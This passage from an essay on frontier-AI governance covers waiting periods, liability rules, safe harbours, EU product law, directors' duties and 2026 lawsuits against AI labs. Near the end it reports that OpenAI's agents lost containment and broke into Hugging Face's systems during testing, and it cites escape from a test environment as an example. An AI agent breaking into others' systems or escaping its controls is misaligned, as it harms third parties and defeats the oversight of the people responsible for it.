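More broadly, Karpf objects to the labs designing their own rules. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. A rule can benefit its author and still be good, so a better test is whether it would make the author do something burdensome that it isn't already doing. Compulsory evaluators would add little burden for Anthropic, which already has them, while a 60-day wait would be much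 more burdensome than its present 14 days.

Amodei also writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted weak rules would ask for more protection than this, because a floor makes it harder for labs to use a weak federal law to block stricter state ones. Congress shows no sign of passing either a floor or a ceiling. Duball reports that it is at an impasse and that Trump still opposes legislation.

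Another worry is that established labs want rules to keep newcomers out, which the Trump administration has called "moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The danger is greatest if the leading labs get to set release dates or decide who passes a test. Audits and evaluators can also burden small companies more, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. California deals with this by applying most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it therefore requires less of a small lab with a dangerous model.

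Waiting periods are a poor way to protect incumbents. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leader and gives everyone behind it time to catch up.

That same effect worries people who think the United States is racing China. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order because he disliked the draft, telling reporters he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. The version he eventually signed only set up a process for labs to share models voluntarily.

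Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He wants to keep strict export controls while seeking cooperation on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Whether the lead is large enough depends on the length of the delay. A delay of 126 days would leave the Americans about five months ahead if the nearest Chinese lab is nine months behind, but they would lose the lead if it is only three months behind.

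Governments can impose some rules on foreign labs too. The EU's requirements apply to any company that sells a covered model there, wherever it trained the model, so a Chinese lab must meet them to sell in Europe. An American law on waiting periods would have less reach, because it would govern how labs use their own models internally, and American officials can't inspect a lab in China.

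## Liability and directors' duties

A lab that can't persuade its rivals to wait may still test for longer if it must pay for more of the harm an accident would cause. In the testing formula, if each week of delay costs 10 units, raising the lab's share of the harm from 40% to 100% increases its testing from zero to 3.7 weeks. Courts and lawmakers can raise that share in several ways, with quite different results.

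### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the lab pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Most American claims over an AI accident would probably rest on negligence today, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead.

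The table applies each rule to the lab with a weekly delay cost of 10 and an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm. The bill includes the cost of the delay.

| Rule | Weeks of testing | Chance of accident | Lab's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays 40% of any harm | 0 | 10% | 40 |
| Strict liability for all harm | 3.7 | 4% | 77 |
| Negligence, with 3.7 weeks as reasonable care | 3.7 | 4% | 37 |
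| Strict liability, but the lab owns only 300 | 0 | 10% | 30 |
| Full insurance, premium falls with testing | 3.7 | 4% | 77 |
| Full insurance, flat premium | 0 | 10% | 100 |

Negligence produces as much testing as strict liability at half the cost to the lab, because a lab that meets the standard owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. It can also keep a lab testing when many victims don't win their cases. If only 40% win, a lab that skips testing expects to pay 40 in damages, more than the 37 it would spend on meeting the standard. Under strict liability with the same odds, the lab doesn't test at all, because each week of testing costs more than it saves in expected damages.

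A negligence standard could offset a launch penalty. Suppose half of the lab's weekly delay cost of 10 is business that moves to a rival. Because the rival gains that money, a week of delay costs society only 5, and the best testing period for society is 6.4 weeks. Under strict liability, the lab still counts the full 10 and stops testing after 3.7 weeks. If courts required 6.4 weeks, the lab would comply, because the delay would cost it 64 and testing for less time would cost it at least 77.

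Negligence law assumes that judges and juries can tell how much testing is reasonable. They may consider what other labs do, but they don't have to accept it as the standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios that could have received weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A lab that tests for six weeks therefore helps people who sue its rivals, by showing that six weeks was feasible. But if nobody knows how to make a model reliably honest, someone harmed by its dishonesty can't point to a precaution that the lab should have taken, so negligence law offers little help. Strict liability offers more, because it doesn't require proof that the lab was careless.

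Compulsory insurance can make a lab careful even if it has no money of its own to lose, because the insurer pays for the accident and charges a premium that reflects the risk. This works only if the insurer can see how long the lab tests. With a flat premium, testing costs the lab 10 a week and saves it nothing. Insurers would therefore want the kind of access that embedded evaluators have, and a careful lab would want to grant it, since in the example it pays 77 instead of 100.

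The largest risks may be too big to insure. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. American nuclear plants have a partial solution. Each operator buys $500 million of private cover and must pay into a common fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each lab a financial reason to object when another cut its testing. But the law caps the nuclear industry's liability at about that total, so operators have no financial reason to guard against damage beyond the cap.

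### Damages that a lab cannot pay

At a weekly cost of 10, the lab tests only if it expects to pay more than 40% of the harm. Bankruptcy can reduce its share to far less than that. Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion at the close of trading on 30 November. If an accident killed a million people and courts valued each life at $13 million, close to the US agencies' figure, the damages would be $13 trillion. Victims who took over the company at that valuation would recover 11% of the damages, and its shares would surely be worth much less by then. Its cash, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion before the share sale, would cover 1% of the damages.

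Harm that nobody can trace to a lab has the same effect. If victims of misuse can identify the responsible model in three cases out of ten, a lab under strict liability expects to pay for only 30% of the harm and again does no testing. The textbook remedy is to multiply the damages, so that a lab caught one time in four pays four times the harm. But this is useless for very large accidents, because a lab that can't pay the original 1,000 can't pay 4,000.

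### Weil's punitive damages

Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters where compensation would be impossible. Weil proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident that the lab can pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the disaster the lab had risked. This would charge the lab for the risk before a disaster could bankrupt it.

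In a hypothetical example, a model has a flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm beyond what the lab could pay, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. The same flaw has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $100 million accident. To make the lab bear the $10 billion, a court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for each of these smaller accidents.

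American courts would not currently make the punitive award in the example, which is 1,000 times the compensation. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil describes the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law. A statute could authorise larger awards, but it isn't clear that they would survive a constitutional challenge.

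Another weak point is that the award depends on the jury's estimate of the risk. In the example, a jury that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion, which Anthropic could pay in cash, but a jury that put it at 1 in 100 would award $1 trillion, which would destroy most labs. Experts disagree by at least that much about catastrophic risk from AI, so a lab could hardly predict what it would owe.

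Labs might also learn to prevent smaller accidents without making disasters any less likely. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller accident is correlated with the risk of disaster. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the precautions that would have stopped it might also prevent something far worse, so the award should be large. If a chatbot libels somebody, there would be little or no extra award, because fixing the libel wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would then have to judge how strongly the two risks are linked, which may be even harder than estimating either one.

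Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem. The reply is persuasive for labs that take the danger seriously and have plenty to lose, but much weaker for labs whose managers think a disaster is impossible, because they will not set money aside for damages they do not expect to owe.

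Insurance could help by replacing those managers' estimate of the risk with the insurer's. Weil's more recent framework combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). A lab would have to pay the premiums before any accident happened and before it could go bankrupt.

### Safe harbours

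A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets a specified standard. It works much like negligence, except that a lab knows the standard in advance and doesn't have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. It rewards a lab for careful work even when no accident would have happened without that work.

How well a safe harbour works depends on the testing standard it sets. If the lab in the example could escape all liability with one week of testing, it would test for only one week, and its chance of an accident would be 8%, about twice the level under strict liability. A weak safe harbour is therefore worse than none if the lab would otherwise pay for all the harm, but better than the present arrangement if that arrangement leads to no testing.

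California came close to creating a safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version of its bill SB 813, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) says certified models would have had civil immunity. The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as a defence that developers could raise against claims for injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. Under a later version, certification would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence.

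SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 without either protection, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records. The law gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to take steps towards choosing and overseeing independent organisations that assess AI risks. A lab that passes such an assessment could still cite it in court as evidence of care, but would get no automatic benefit. The weaker law at least avoids a problem with the original design, which would have let labs choose whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy.

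The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and keep them up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The bill doesn't require any particular amount of testing, so a lab could qualify by honestly describing a poorly tested model. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

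### Using a lab's caution against it

A lab might hesitate to fix a model if a court could treat the fix as an admission that the old version was dangerous. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes some of this worry. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the victim can't use that measure to prove negligence or a defect. The victim can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was possible if the company denies that it was.

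The rule protects only measures taken after the injury, so it is poorly suited to cautious launches. Suppose a lab announces in November that it is holding back its next model because its misuse filters aren't good enough. In December, someone uses the lab's current model, which has similar filters, to attack a hospital. The hospital can cite the November announcement as evidence that the lab knew about the weakness. A lawyer who foresaw this might have advised the lab to keep its reasons private or to launch on schedule.

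Strict liability could weaken even the existing protection. California has a similar rule for its own courts, but in 1974 the state's supreme court decided that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The judges thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. That reasoning fits a lab with millions of users reasonably well, provided victims can trace the harm to the lab.

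Lawmakers could extend the protection to voluntary delays and stricter filters that a lab adopts before anyone gets hurt. Victims would lose some useful evidence. A fair compromise might bar victims from using the decision to delay as evidence but let them use the test results behind it, which better show what the lab knew.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of personal data because of a defect does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

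The directive also deals with some of the problems of tracing harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. Member states can no longer cap the total that a producer owes for deaths and injuries from identical products. These rules raise the share of the harm that a lab should expect to pay for.

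Under European law, a product isn't defective merely because a better version comes out, so releasing a stricter filter doesn't by itself make a lab's old one defective. But a company can be liable if it fails to supply security updates that a product needs to stay safe.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and not for purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It also does not cover models that a lab keeps for internal use. Courts will decide when failing to catch a dangerous request makes a model defective, and their decisions will determine how much the directive matters for misuse. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

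### Whether shareholders can sue over a delay

Directors sometimes overstate how far their duty to shareholders requires them to keep up with rivals. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, courts normally leave business decisions to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the outcome. A board that delays a model for a month can argue that an accident would cost the company more than the delay, and a judge is very unlikely to second-guess it.

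Directors face more legal risk from ignoring safety than from being too cautious. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and settled it in 2021 for $237.5 million. Such suits give boards a reason to ask about testing, even though they are hard to win and insurers usually pay. No comparable settlement has involved a board accused of testing too much.

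Shareholders have a better chance in court if a company misleads them about a delay. In June 2025, Apple shareholder Eric Tucker sued the company over its late Siri upgrade. He alleged that Apple had overstated how soon the new features would be ready, and that it had no working prototype when it presented them in June 2024. He didn't claim that Apple should have released an unfinished assistant on time.

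To win a case like this, shareholders must show that the company made a false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The loss can be hard to prove. Most of the fall in Apple's shares on the Monday after its Siri statement matched a fall in the wider market. Courts rely on event studies to allow for such market moves, but Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen warn in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that a rival's gain can distort the result. When Intel announced a long delay to its chip technology in July 2020, AMD's shares rose, so using an industry index that included AMD would have inflated the damages Intel's shareholders could claim.

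These rules give a lab good reason not to promise a launch date and to be honest about why a model is late. A lab that blamed safety for a delay caused by poor performance would risk a suit when the real reason emerged. So would a lab that claimed six weeks of testing after cutting it to four. Securities law therefore makes a public company's explanation for a delay somewhat more believable, even without an outside auditor.

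A shareholder would have a weak claim over Anthropic's own delay. Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow the frontier alone, and a month later it announced a six-week delay by itself. A shareholder might argue that this was the natural reading and that the prospectus was misleading. Buyers in a public offering don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. But the law measures their loss from the offer price of $83, and the shares stood at $121 on 3 December, so they would have nothing to recover.

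### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors extra protection when they choose caution. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could therefore delay a model because it might harm outsiders, without having to argue that the delay would benefit shareholders.

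Delaware's courts accept this balancing if directors are informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve the decision. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets* notes that shareholders need 2% of the stock, or $2 million of it, to sue over the balance. At $121 a share, $2 million is about 16,500 Anthropic shares, so many funds would qualify.

The same leeway protects a board that chooses speed. Only shareholders can sue under the balancing duty, so people harmed by a model can't, and a court would also defer to the board if a shareholder sued because they thought the company was reckless. Legal experts said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that Anthropic has wide latitude in deciding whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit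 becomes costly".

A company's legal form probably matters most in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have broken their duty by refusing it, whatever they thought of Musk. A public benefit charter is meant to let a board refuse such an offer. The boards of ordinary companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, can already legally delay a model.

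Who controls a company can matter more than how its directors' duties are worded. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that appoint guardians of their mission who can override investors. Only three companies have tried this, and Fortune sums up their record as one spectacular failure, one meltdown and Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Directors who delayed a very profitable model would need the support of those founders and employees far more than a good legal defence.

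### The suits of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. They are not asking for damages. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices.

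Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

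To be entitled to sue, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, a requirement for private parties since 2004. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to counter the practice. The nonprofits could try that argument, but spending on the lawsuit itself wouldn't count.

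The plaintiffs must then show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. Hacking is the easiest to connect to an existing law, although computer crime laws usually require intent, and the labs will reply that they never intended their agents to break in. No law bans the development of superintelligence. The complaint also argues that the labs' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The labs can answer that California's lawmakers considered catastrophic AI risk and chose to require disclosure. Even a sympathetic judge might prefer a narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents without proper containment, to a freeze on the industry.

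A freeze would not reward care either, because it would stop a lab with excellent safeguards and a lab with none on the same day. It would remove the launch penalty among the five defendants, since none could release a new model, but developers elsewhere could carry on.

Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings protect a company against shareholders who later say they weren't told about the danger, but they also give its opponents evidence that it knew. If the suit succeeds mainly because of these statements, other labs may become less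 candid about risk.

Labs also face a suit for the opposite reason. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that subscribers accuse the four labs of illegally agreeing to slow down, but don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. Neither group's complaint therefore applies to a lab that delays a model alone.

State governments have stronger cases than the nonprofits, partly because they don't have to show they lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after that request. The timing suggests legal pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI also had the recent break-ins to worry about. Eight more states sued the company in October.

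California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November with a suit over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A court can judge a claim about specific failures like these much more easily than one about the future of superintelligence.

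California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million, which it earns in about 18 minutes. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, but the state has also asked for orders on how OpenAI tests its models, and those could cost the company far more. The orders would also address a danger missing from the testing formula, in which each week of testing makes an accident less likely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an extra week in a badly secured environment could have increased the danger.
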